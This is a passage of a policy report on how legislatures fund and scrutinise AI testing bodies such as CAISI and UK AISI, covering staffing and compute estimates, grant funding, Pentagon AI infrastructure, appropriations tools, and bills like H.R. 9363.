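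The rule still gives the larger version of CAISI a plausible total of $5.7 million, about twice the middle case and a quarter of the high case. It would give the smaller version only about $1.8 million. That figure is more doubtful because a small agency pays the same price per token as a large one and may have to test just as many models.

Secure facilities fit the rule even less well. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff. It treats secure compute as a separate purchase because some evaluations require the agency to hold a model's parameters, which a hostile government might try to steal.

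The memo suggests that 128 to 512 GPUs might be enough. Renting them for a year at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost between $2.8 million and $11.2 million. The whole centre, including a facility disconnected from the internet and built to withstand attacks by other governments, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. An agency needs that kind of protection for a dangerous model whether 50 people work on it or 150, so the cost can't be estimated as a percentage of payroll.

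IFP's estimate could still be right, because CAISI could test closed models through their developers' services and use the Energy Department's laboratories for its most sensitive work, which the Federation of American Scientists also suggests as a first step. A committee needs to know which arrangement a request assumes, because the difference in cost could exceed CAISI's entire budget.

### If the builders cannot move on

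If IFP is wrong that most engineers can move to other work once they have built the first tests, the first year's total would not change, but other functions would have too few people later. Suppose that 35 of the 70 people developing evaluations and standards write tests, and that they finish a full set in a year. If the tests last five years, 7 people can keep the set up to date and 28 can move on. If the tests last 14 months, 30 have to stay and only 5 can move. An agency that had promised to run many more tests in the second year, counting on all 28, would be short by 23.

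A multi-year request should show how many people would move between functions each year and how long the agency expects its tests to last.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI is a natural comparison because it already has about as much money as IFP wants for CAISI. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $86 million, and more than 100 technical staff.

It lists seven examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control (overseeing AI systems that may not behave as intended), autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. It does not give the staff or money for any of them. Even if it did, a committee would not know how much went to each function, because a cyber team might build tests, run them and advise ministers.

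More information is public about grants. The Alignment Project funds outside research with grants of up to £1 million. When the project launched, DIGIT reported that it would also offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and access to private venture capital. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the fund was supporting 60 projects in eight countries. If the £27 million covers all of them, the average is at most about £450,000 per project.

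A minister called the £27 million project a "funding consortium" in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). UK AISI lists its backers, which include the Canadian and Australian institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charitable funders. The £27 million is not a share of UK AISI's £66 million. Public sources do not show how much of the £27 million comes from British taxpayers or in which years UK AISI will spend it.

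AISI says it can "mobilize" over £15 million in grants. If all of that came from one year of its own budget, grants would take up 23% of that budget. The share could be much lower, because "mobilize" could also cover other funders' money or several years of spending. The UK government separately announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research, with grants of up to £200,000.

Joint funding lets the same amount of public money support more research, and it is reasonable for developers to help pay for alignment research because they benefit from it. But OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the fund while UK AISI was testing the company's models. Parliament would want to know who chooses the projects and what would happen if a company withdrew.

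The programme may also be temporary. Capacity reported in February that a second round of grants was due later in the year. By August, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A select committee could ask whether money set aside for a second round has moved to another function.

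The other large gap in the figures is AISI's use of compute. AISI has priority access to national machines that together represent over £1.5 billion of investment. If a year's use were worth even 1% of that, it would add £15 million to the real cost of AISI's work. Unless the hours AISI uses are published, nobody outside government can compare how AISI and CAISI divide their resources.

Australia's institute had only A$3.5 million for its first financial year, so even a modest contribution to a British-led fund could be a noticeable share of its budget. Senators could ask how much it gave and what it decided not to do as a result.

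### What the next million buys

To decide whether an agency should spend more on building tests, a committee needs to know how much another million dollars would add in each function. It can't work this out just from knowing that the agency spends 40% of its money on building tests.

The table gives illustrative answers, using the earlier figures of 1,600 working hours per person a year and 480 staff hours per quick test. It also assumes that a person costs $200,000 a year and that a quick test uses $60,000 of compute. Safeguard testing takes two people four weeks and $30,000 of compute per model.

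| Function | What $1 million might buy | When it would be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | About 107 hacking tasks | The agency can't afford to run the tests it already has |
| Running quick tests | Tests of 8 models | The best models already solve nearly every task |
| Testing safeguards | Tests of 14 models | Developers ignore the results |
| Alignment research | 4 researchers, with $200,000 of compute | Developers are already doing the same research |
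| Monitoring, standards or advice | 5 people | They have no new results to work with |
| Outside grants | 3 grants of £200,000, and 1 person to manage them | Nobody has time to use the findings |

These results have no common unit, so arithmetic alone can't rank 107 hacking tasks against tests of eight models. But it can show which resource is the bottleneck. Money spent elsewhere may add nothing until the agency has more of that resource.

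Suppose an agency employs three engineers, one cyber specialist, one biologist and one team leader, and has $1.2 million for compute. Each quick test needs 160 hours from engineers, 160 from a cyber specialist, 80 from a biologist and 80 from a team leader. The engineers have time for 30 tests a year, and the biologist, the team leader and the compute budget could each support 20. But the cyber specialist has time for only ten, so the agency would complete ten even if it received another $1 million for compute.

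The agency could get a second cyber specialist without a larger budget in either of two ways:

| | Now | Replace one engineer | Move $200,000 from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests a year | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Engineers' hours left for building tests | 3,200 | 0 | 2,240 |
| Compute money left over | $600,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

Replacing an engineer doubles the number of tests the agency runs but leaves no time to build new ones. That might be acceptable for a year if the existing tests are still hard enough. Moving money from compute adds six tests a year instead of ten, but leaves the engineers enough time to write about 30 new tasks. This is probably the better choice for an agency whose tests soon become too easy.

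Moving the $200,000 also changes what the agency should ask for next. Compute becomes the bottleneck, so another $200,000 for compute would let the agency run four more tests. Before the move, the same money would have added none. A request that was wasteful last year may therefore be sensible this year, or the reverse.

The example uses yearly averages, so it leaves out the extra people needed when several models arrive at once. The law may also limit how the agency can move money. A committee can still look for a bottleneck by asking how many tests are ready to run but waiting for compute, how many results are waiting for a specialist, and which part of its budget the agency left unspent. Unspent compute money alongside a queue of unread results would point clearly to a shortage of specialists.

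### Work that others already do

Another million dollars achieves less if another agency or a developer is already doing the same work. IFP partly accounts for this. It assigns few staff to tests of general ability, because companies already do them well, and it expects the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security to help build tests that need expertise in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also gives a low staffing estimate for research on hidden backdoors in models, because much of that work can happen outside government.

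The Federation of American Scientists would give this kind of research more weight. Its memo makes research on AI alignment, control and security one of CAISI+'s three core functions. It proposes that 40–60% of staff work on technical research, including evaluations and alignment, and another 25–35% on security, including attempts to misuse models. The two proposals partly reflect different views of what developers and universities will do without government money, and a committee can ask for evidence on that.

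Some duplication is useful. If a developer reports that its tests found its model can't help someone build a weapon, a public agency can repeat those tests so that the government doesn't have to rely on the company's word. The agency should still avoid paying to build a test that another agency has already built. It can often use the other agency's questions and add a few of its own that the developer has never seen.

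Duplication can also occur within one agency. Nearly two-thirds of the AI budget that NIST requested for 2027 would fund work outside CAISI, and IFP notes that CAISI's responsibilities now overlap considerably with those of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. If both plan to write standards for testing AI agents, one could write them and the other could review the draft.

Fist and colleagues propose making CAISI the central source of expertise and evaluations, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the security agencies and the Treasury manage the risks in their own fields. This division would reduce duplication only if those agencies used CAISI's results instead of setting up their own testing teams. Before funding the same kind of test at two agencies, a committee could ask each one which decision it would make differently if it had its own result.

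### Forty-six billion dollars of infrastructure

Dividing CAISI's budget well matters less if its testers could use far more compute elsewhere in government. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 1,700 times the $27 million requested for CAISI.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the item in one paragraph. The money would pay for a shared computing "backbone", regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some facilities that contractors own and run, and portable computing units for use in the field. The paragraph does not mention evaluation, safety or testing. The attached budget table divides the sum into three lines:

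| Budget line | Request | Type of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion | Procurement |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion | Operation and maintenance |
| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion | Procurement |

Only the smallest line has AI in its title. The largest is titled "Major Equipment" and also includes $1 billion for a national investment fund. This may explain why DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reported that the AI money would help set up that fund. The department's table lists the fund's $1 billion separately from the $29.5 billion.

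DefenseScoop quotes other budget documents that describe the $29.5 billion as an "AI Arsenal" of hardened data centres, GPUs and supercomputers at several sites. From this, a committee can learn what the department wants to buy, but not who would use it. Some of the compute might go to testing the military's own AI systems, and some to training models or analysing intelligence. The amount for safety work could be zero or several billion dollars.

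Secrecy does not obviously explain the gap. The Department of War refers readers to classified documents for a separate $2.4 billion item on "AI-enabled deterrence", but not for the infrastructure. Adding a sentence on evaluation would also cost little, since the department estimates that it spent about $16,000 preparing the whole document, which covers $350 billion of requests.

Earlier budgets provide little basis for comparison. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports that the $4.2 billion line had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, calls the $46 billion a multi-year investment, so that figure is not comparable with CAISI's annual budget.

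The Pentagon asked for the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. According to MeriTalk, House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated", partly because it puts regular purchases through a process with different deadlines and committees. The members who examine CAISI's request for a few million dollars of compute may therefore never compare it with the Pentagon's request.

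A very small part of the Pentagon's compute could make a large difference to CAISI. Renting 512 GPUs, the top of the Federation of American Scientists' range, would cost about $11.2 million a year, or 0.024% of $46 billion. The Department of War describes its plan as "Joint and Interagency", and an official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, but neither statement allocates any computing time to CAISI.

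Congress could ask the department how many GPU-hours it will reserve for evaluations, which agencies may use them, and how quickly those agencies can start testing when a new model arrives. It should also ask how much the staff who run the evaluations will cost. If the department can't answer, nobody should count any of the $46 billion as money for AI safety.

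## Legal tools that can require the link

Some agencies will write down the whole chain from objective to outcome because their managers find it useful. A legislature that wants to be sure of getting it has to ask. The US Congress can do so with tools ranging from a question at a hearing to a law that withholds money. The table lists eight tools in rough order of strength. "The act" means the annual appropriations act.

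| Tool | Who starts it | What the agency must do, and when | Does it bind? | If the agency ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee question | Any member of the committee | Answer at the hearing, or in writing by a date the chair sets | No, unless the committee issues a subpoena | Criticism and harder questions next year |
| Report language | An appropriations committee | Send a report or give a briefing, often 30 to 180 days after the act | Not legally | The committee may cut the next budget |
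| Reporting duty in statute | Congress, in any law | Report by a fixed date, usually every year | Yes | No automatic penalty |
| Spend plan | Congress, usually in the act | Show how it will divide the money, 30 to 45 days after the act | Yes | No automatic penalty |
| Separate budget line | Congress, in the act | Spend the sum only on the named item | Yes | Officials may break federal spending law |
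| Minimum or maximum amount | Congress, in the act, or a committee in its report | Keep spending within the limits | Only if it is in the act | The same as for a budget line, if it binds |
| Limit on moving money | Congress, in the act | Notify the committees, often 30 days before the change | Yes | The agency cannot lawfully make the change |
| Money withheld until a document arrives | Congress, in the act | Deliver the document before spending | Yes | The money stays unspent |

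Budget lines, minimums and maximums control where money goes, but they don't require anyone to explain the amount. A legislature that wants a documented link may therefore find a reporting duty or a spend plan more useful than a legally stronger tool.

### Questions and report language

A question is the quickest tool because it needs no vote, but members tend to ask about the figures in front of them. For a budget hearing in July 2026, the House Science Committee gave its members a table of the White House science office's funding. Its columns showed the past two years, the request and the change, all in dollars or percentages. If the committee's staff added a column to NIST's figures showing how many models CAISI tests, members would be more likely to ask about workload.

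Report language is an instruction in the document that an appropriations committee publishes with its bill. The Senate committee calls this document an explanatory statement. The *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, quotes a very short instruction for the National Science Foundation to pause some new policies and give an update within 30 days of enactment.

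In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that instructions in committee reports do not legally bind an agency. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committee will write their next budget. The verb also matters. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators "directed" the Treasury to brief them within 180 days on the risk that AI models could exploit unknown software flaws at banks, but only "encouraged" the General Services Administration to brief them on cloud security.

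Congress can make part of a committee report binding by referring to it in the act. The U.S. House of Representatives' fiscal 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department provides $1 billion for NIST's research and requires that $274.6 million of it go to local projects in the amounts listed in the committee's report. NIST may not move that money to anything else. The committee's figure of up to $15 million for CAISI is not binding, because the same paragraph of the bill mentions neither CAISI nor the figure. One more sentence in the bill could make it binding too.

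### Duties and plans written into law

A statutory duty to report binds the agency, but if a report is late or empty, Congress can do little except complain, ask its auditors to investigate or change the next budget. Even an accurate report may be useless if the law requires too little detail. The U.S. House bill would require the Commerce Department to report its unspent balances every quarter, by account. CAISI's money is in NIST's research account, so the department could comply fully without showing whether CAISI had spent anything.

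Under that duty, a department whose accounting system cannot produce a required figure must supply what it can and identify the gap. If the same rule applied to compute, NIST could not leave compute out of a table just because no object class covers it.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department's budget justification for fiscal 2028 to estimate the cost of every NIST construction project worth more than $5 million, including its needs in each of the following five years. A similar rule for CAISI's staff and compute would give Congress the explanation with the request, before any vote. Committees need to keep such rules up to date. The matching rule for the weather agency calls for estimates in the fiscal 2027 justification, but the administration had already published its 2027 budget when the committee approved the bill.

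Legislators receive spend plans after they have voted on the funding. The bill requires the Commerce Department to submit one, signed by the head of the department, within 45 days of enactment, but does not specify how detailed it must be. NASA, which the same bill funds, has to break its plan down by "theme, program, project, and activity". The Commerce Department has no such requirement, so it could present NIST's research as a single $1 billion item.

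### The Treasury model

The Senate's fiscal 2027 proposal for the Treasury contains the most useful American model for CAISI. MeriTalk reports that the proposal would provide $59 million for a cybersecurity account, slightly more than NIST's whole AI budget for 2026. Within 30 days of enactment, the Treasury would have to send both appropriations committees a plan outlining how each programme, project and activity supports its cybersecurity strategy.

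This requirement is in the bill itself, so it would bind the Treasury if Congress passed the bill, whereas the AI briefing is only in the explanatory statement. Officials would also find it hard to hide an activity that serves no part of the strategy, because the plan has to cover each activity separately.

Congress would have to make the requirement more specific for CAISI. Almost any activity "supports" an aim as broad as American dominance in AI, so CAISI would first need to publish narrower goals, such as warning security agencies about a dangerous model within ten working days. The plan would also need to cover workload and compute, which the Treasury's version does not require. To help Congress decide how much money to provide, the same table has to appear in the budget justification, because a plan that arrives after the vote can only show how CAISI will divide it.

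### Budget lines, minimums and maximums

CAISI is large enough for its own budget line. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026) includes a line of $1.374 million for the immediate office of the deputy transport secretary. CAISI's ceiling for 2026 was more than seven times that amount.

If CAISI had its own budget line, its funding would be easier to follow from year to year, and NIST could not spend the money on other laboratories. But NIST would also find it harder to help CAISI in an emergency, such as by adding money when several dangerous models arrived at once. Congress can reduce this problem by letting NIST add a limited amount after notifying the committees.

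Setting a minimum and a maximum gives managers more freedom than setting a fixed amount. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the House committee told NASA to spend between $55.3 million and $97.5 million on commercial satellite data. Without a minimum, NIST could have given CAISI nothing in 2026 and still stayed within its limit.

The bill that funds CAISI already sets a binding minimum for another purpose. Both the House version and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) require the trade agency to spend at least $16.4 million on enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese goods. Congress could similarly give CAISI at least $8 million and at most $15 million, to use invented figures.

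A minimum for compute alone would be riskier. If CAISI lacked cyber specialists, it might have to buy computing time that nobody could use. Congress would do better to set a minimum for CAISI as a whole and ask it to report a figure for compute.

### Moving money and holding it back

A spend plan is of little use if managers can abandon it a month later. Section 505 of the U.S. House bill requires an agency to give the appropriations committees 30 days' notice before making certain changes, including adding more than $500,000 or 5% to a programme, whichever is less, or cutting its funding or staff by 5%. The agency would have to give notice before adding more than $500,000 to a $15 million CAISI budget or cutting $750,000 from it.

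These limits protect CAISI only if it counts as a programme. If the programme were all of NIST's AI work, NIST could move $3 million from CAISI to another AI project without notice, because the programme's total would stay the same. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a different bill, defines a "program, project, and activity" as any item with a dollar amount in an appropriations act or the accompanying reports. If Congress used that definition for section 505, CAISI would count as a programme once the act or its reports gave it a dollar amount.

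Section 505 also covers relocating employees and renaming offices. If this wording had applied in October 2026, the Commerce Department might have needed to notify the committees before it renamed CAISI or sent three senior officials to the White House. The department could have argued that neither change involved moving money, so if Congress wants notice of such changes, it should say so clearly.

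The Senate's transport bill requires the transport secretary to get the committees' approval for some reorganisations, not just to notify them. Such a requirement may not be enforceable, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give part of itself a veto over executive decisions. Agencies often wait for the committees' agreement anyway to avoid a dispute over the next budget.

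The strongest tool is to withhold money until an agency submits a document. If the patent office collects more in fees than Congress expects, the U.S. House of Representatives' bill would require it to submit a spending plan and follow the section 505 procedure before using the extra money. NASA would have to do the same with its main spending plan. If Congress extended this rule to CAISI, officials would have a strong reason to finish documenting the link on time.

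Congress should not withhold CAISI's whole budget. Testers would have to stop work while officials in another office finished a table, and a dangerous model might come out in the meantime. It is safer to withhold part of an increase, especially money for posts that NIST has not yet filled. The House bill sets no expiry date for NIST's research money, so a delay would not cause CAISI to lose it.

The tool also depends on the administration wanting to spend the money. An administration that had lost interest in testing could never send the document, then blame the condition for CAISI's lack of funds. Congress can protect existing work by applying the condition only to the increase and setting a minimum for the rest.

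### What H.R. 9363 would require

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would create an annual reporting duty specifically for CAISI. Under subsection (i) of the House Science Committee's version, the Commerce Secretary would have to report within 90 days of each President's budget, starting with fiscal 2027. The report must cover:

- CAISI's budget for the year;
- its consultations with other agencies;
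- its goals, priorities and metrics;
- international competition in AI, including a comparison of American systems with those of foreign adversaries;
- gaps in talent or personnel, with ideas for recruitment;
- new capabilities that could affect national or economic security, including those CAISI expects in the next few years.

These provide most of the information needed to document the link. For example, if CAISI expects models to become much better at biology and says it has no biologist, a committee can see a reason for a larger budget.

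But the bill does not require the Secretary to connect the items. A report could give a budget of $20 million, a goal of keeping America secure, a metric of twelve published reports, a shortage of cyber specialists and a warning about AI agents. That report would cover those subjects adequately, but readers could not tell whether any of the $20 million would go to hiring cyber specialists or testing agents. Subsection (i) also doesn't mention compute, so CAISI could include its cost in the budget total without giving a separate figure. And "budget" could mean either the sum the President requested or the sum CAISI has to spend.

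The report could also arrive too late to inform committee votes. In 2026, the President's budget came out in April, so a report 90 days later would have arrived around July. The House subcommittee voted on its Commerce bill on 30 April and the full committee on 13 May. Even if the President met the usual legal deadline, the first Monday in February, the report could arrive in early May. It would also bypass the appropriators.

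If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline for the fiscal 2027 report would already have passed, so the first report that could influence a vote would be the one for fiscal 2028. The section would expire in December 2031, five years after enactment, although it authorises money for all of fiscal 2032.

The bill addresses resources more directly in a study that the Secretary "may" conduct on whether CAISI should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. The study would have to recommend "amounts of funding", but a Secretary who did not want to defend a figure could avoid producing one by not conducting the study.

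### A clause that would connect the items

The following clause is an illustration and is not part of any bill. It could be added to subsection (i).

> The report shall include a table that states, for each main function of the Center:
>
> (A) the function's goal, and who needs the results;
>
> (B) the number and type of evaluations the Center plans, as a range where the number is uncertain;
>
> (C) the full-time equivalent staff, compute, contracts and other resources the work needs, and how the Director calculated them;
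>
> (D) the compute in dollars and in tokens, processor-hours or another suitable unit, including any compute the Center receives free of charge;
>
> (E) what the Center will deliver, to whom and by when, and how it will find out whether the recipients used it;
>
> (F) what the Center would deliver without a funding increase;
>
> (G) the actual figures for the last completed fiscal year; and
>
> (H) any money the Center must repay, and when.
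>
> The Secretary shall include this table in the budget justification for the same year and send it to the Committees on Appropriations of both chambers. The Secretary may put details that would expose a test, a security weakness or a developer's confidential plans in a closed annex, but shall publish the total staff and compute for the Center.

Putting the table in the budget justification would solve the timing problem, and the rest of the report could still follow within 90 days. The closed annex would fit the bill's confidentiality rules, which stop CAISI from publishing a developer's information without consent and prevent governments from using it to regulate that developer. The rules do not expressly prevent the Secretary from showing that information to a committee in private.

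Item (H) would show whether CAISI has to repay any of the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. MeriTalk, citing the Government Accountability Office, reports that in February 2024 the fund began requiring new projects to repay at least half of their money. The fund announced CAISI's award five months later. If the rule applied without an exception, CAISI would owe at least $5 million, which is half of its maximum appropriation for 2026.

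A calculation is easier to challenge than a paragraph of aims, especially with last year's actual figures beside it, although officials could still fill in every cell of the table and explain very little. Congress could also use the procedure in section 505 to make part of the increase conditional on receiving the table.

Putting much more detail in a permanent law would be a mistake, because tokens may not be a useful unit in five years and CAISI may divide its functions differently. The law can require the link between money and work, and the appropriations committees can use report language to change the table's layout each year.

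### The competing bills

H.R. 9363 is not law. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). By mid-September it had cleared only the Science Committee. Obernolte hopes for a vote in December, which would leave little time, because any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. If H.R. 9363 lapses, its supporters would have to reintroduce it and could add a clause like the one above.

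U.S. Senate bill S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would establish CAISI with a broader mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Senator Todd Young introduced it in February with Senators Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. CAISI's 17 functions would include supporting attempts to break AI systems' defences, but also listing jobs that need AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud.

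By comparison, H.R. 9363 lists seven duties and concentrates on evaluations, security and foreign competition. With the same budget, the Senate's version of CAISI could do much less testing. S. 3952 also has a section for a progress report. Because the bill gives CAISI so many functions, the report would need to show how much staff time and money each one used. Without those figures, the centre could show progress on several cheap tasks while doing very few tests.

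The Great American AI Act, a broader bill that Obernolte has worked on with Representative Lori Trahan, has a ceiling five times as high as H.R. 9363's. The higher ceiling would make the documented link more important but would not by itself require one.

### The fiscal 2027 appropriations

Congress had enacted none of the twelve regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2027 by 30 November 2026, two months into the fiscal year. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still* reports that the House had passed three and the Senate none. Federal agencies were working under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps funding largely at the previous year's level. The resolution was due to expire on 11 December.

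So neither the administration's request of $27 million for CAISI nor the House committee's figure of up to $15 million had taken effect. The House's NIST paragraph leaves about $725 million for research outside local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary*. The paragraph does not reserve any of that money for CAISI.

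The Senate Appropriations Committee published its text for the Commerce Department on 12 November. In the introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research in general terms, alongside quantum science and climate research. The two chambers still have to agree on a final act. For 2026, their negotiators put CAISI's maximum funding in a joint explanatory statement, and they could use the next one to request a documented link.

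The delay would also push back the spend plan. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reports that the White House was preparing for another temporary law lasting until 31 March 2027. If Congress passed the full act that day, the Commerce Department's 45-day deadline would fall on 15 May, with less than five months of the fiscal year left. A 30-day limit like the Treasury's would move the deadline to 30 April.

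Congress could give CAISI more money sooner through an "anomaly", an exception to the frozen funding levels. The requests Akin describes are mainly for defence and NASA's Moon programme. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that some Democrats wanted a shorter extension, ending in February.

A long extension would leave much of the decision to the next Congress. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January and predicts that they will seek limits on "pocket rescissions". In a pocket rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress decides. Under the House bill, NIST's research money would not expire, so it would be less vulnerable to this. An administration could still delay spending it, so a committee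 should compare the spend plan with the quarterly balances.

### Budget documents in the EU, the UK and Australia

The European Commission must attach a legislative financial statement to any proposed law that would affect the EU budget. This standard form sets out objectives, indicators, costs and the number of staff needed each year, and it can document the link.

In the statement accompanying its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that it would need five full-time staff to prepare 13 to 16 meetings, draft reports, continue policy work and deal with national authorities. It estimated that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which would oversee AI systems used by the EU's own institutions, would need another five. At the Commission's average staff cost at the time, roughly €150,000 per person, the total would be about €1.5 million a year. Readers can challenge the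 estimate by asking whether five people could do that work.

The Commission was much less certain about national authorities. It expected each to need between one and 25 full-time staff, or between 27 and 675 people across 27 countries.

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, so its estimates did not cover the staff or compute needed to test those models. Legislators added the rules during negotiations. In May 2024, the Commission announced that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff, whose work would also cover subjects such as innovation and research. An estimate made with the original proposal can be badly out of date by the time the law takes effect. The EU would need to repeat the estimate in its annual budget to keep the link useful.

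In the United Kingdom, each department sends its select committee a memorandum with its spending request, called an Estimate. The memorandum explains the main changes in spending since the previous year, and the committee can use it before the vote. Treasury guidance, rather than a statute, requires the memorandum. If it is poor, the committee's main response is to criticise it and question officials.

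UK AISI's £66 million is less than 1% of a departmental budget of well over £10 billion, most of which pays for research. Ministers could change UK AISI's funding considerably without noticeably changing the total. The science committee could ask the department to add a one-page table for UK AISI to the memorandum, which would not require new legislation.

Australian departments publish Portfolio Budget Statements with the budget. These divide spending into broad outcomes and the programmes that serve them, with performance measures for each programme. Rules also require departments to report their results against these measures afterwards. The formal link between spending and results is therefore stronger than in the UK, but a programme is usually much larger than the AI Safety Institute.

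The Australian budget papers list a new policy separately in the year the government announces it. After that, a department can include its funding in a programme total. Senators can see the institute's four-year total, but they may have to ask at an estimates hearing how much it spent in its second year or how many evaluators it employed.

### Where an AI testing body disappears

| Place | What the legislature votes on | Where the testing body may be visible |
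|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's research account, $1 billion in the House bill | The committee's report and NIST's budget justification |
| European Union | Lines for the Commission's administration and digital programmes | A financial statement, if a new law changes the office's work |
| United Kingdom | Spending limits for the whole department | The Estimates memorandum, if the department includes a separate figure |
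| Australia | Departmental outcomes | The entry for a new policy, or an answer to a senator |

A testing body's budget is usually too small to appear separately in the spending that legislators vote on. Reporting thresholds can also exempt it from scrutiny. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill requires agencies to report cost increases of 10% or more, but only on projects totalling more than $75 million. Even NIST's entire AI programme, at the $73 million requested for 2027, would fall just below that threshold.

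Committees should therefore name the body in any reporting rule instead of relying on its size to trigger the requirement. They also have to name compute separately, because an agency can describe the body in detail and still omit the compute figure, as NIST did for 2027.

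## Funding a capability that cannot yet be specified

Congress can require CAISI to show how it calculated a budget, but some of the figures it needs may not exist yet. Representative Jay Obernolte faced this problem in June 2026, when the House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363, his bill to write CAISI into law. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million a year, because he thought the smaller sum would not cover CAISI's responsibilities, but he withdrew it. According to Roll Call, he told the committee that "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

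### Where the $20 million and the $100 million came from

Obernolte had support for the larger sum. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee, chairman Brian Babin backed an increase and said funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment, FedScoop reports.

Transformer gives a procedural explanation, citing two people familiar with the discussions. House bills may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. This fits Babin's remark that he wanted to authorise CAISI in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". It fits less well with the House Science Committee's record, which lists Obernolte's larger amendment as offered and withdrawn, whereas Transformer reports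 that the rule stopped larger amendments before their formal introduction. Obernolte may have offered his mainly to put the higher figure on the record.

The ceiling explains why the bill contains $20 million, but not what CAISI could do with that sum. The appropriators have not published any calculation behind the figure. They proposed less for fiscal 2027, up to $15 million, while the administration wanted $27 million.

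The $100 million has no published calculation either. It matches the yearly average in the earlier Great American AI Act draft, which would have given CAISI $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At a hearing in July, Obernolte still thought the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year", but he did not say how many models that would cover. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI without proposing an amount, although one of them, IFP, had its own estimate of $84 million.

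On the day Obernolte withdrew his amendment, the committee gave CAISI three more tasks by voice vote: work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The committee provided no money for them. If each task needed only two people, at about $200,000 per person, the three would cost $1.2 million a year, or 6% of the authorised sum.

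Obernolte was right that nobody could calculate the exact amount, but that was equally true of the $20 million for each of the next six years that stayed in the bill.

### Four separate unknowns

A committee can make more progress by asking exactly what is unknown. At least four open questions make CAISI's budget uncertain, and each affects a different part of the cost.

| Unknown | What it changes most | A suitable way to fund it |
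|---|---|---|
| What models will be able to do | The fields in which CAISI needs specialists | A reserve that CAISI can use for a new field |
| Which tests will reveal it | The number of people building tests | Steady funding for test-building |
| How many models need testing | Compute and testing staff | A range, with the chance that each budget is enough |
| What access developers will give | Secure facilities, and staff who can work to a developer's timetable | Separate plans for different laws and agreements |

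The committee's new duty on autonomous AI research illustrates uncertainty about what models will do. To assess that research, CAISI needs people who understand how developers train and improve models, and a team of biologists and cyber specialists might not include any. CAISI's funding has not grown with its responsibilities. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026.

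Even if an agency correctly predicts that models will improve at hacking, it may not have a test that measures the improvement. UK AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenders, so they show little about how a model would perform against a well-protected target. The institute is now adding defences and building new networks. A budget based only on the number of models tested would leave out this work.

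The number of models to test is hard to forecast partly because the same model can change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The later version solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. An agency that counted product names would have planned to test one model instead of two.

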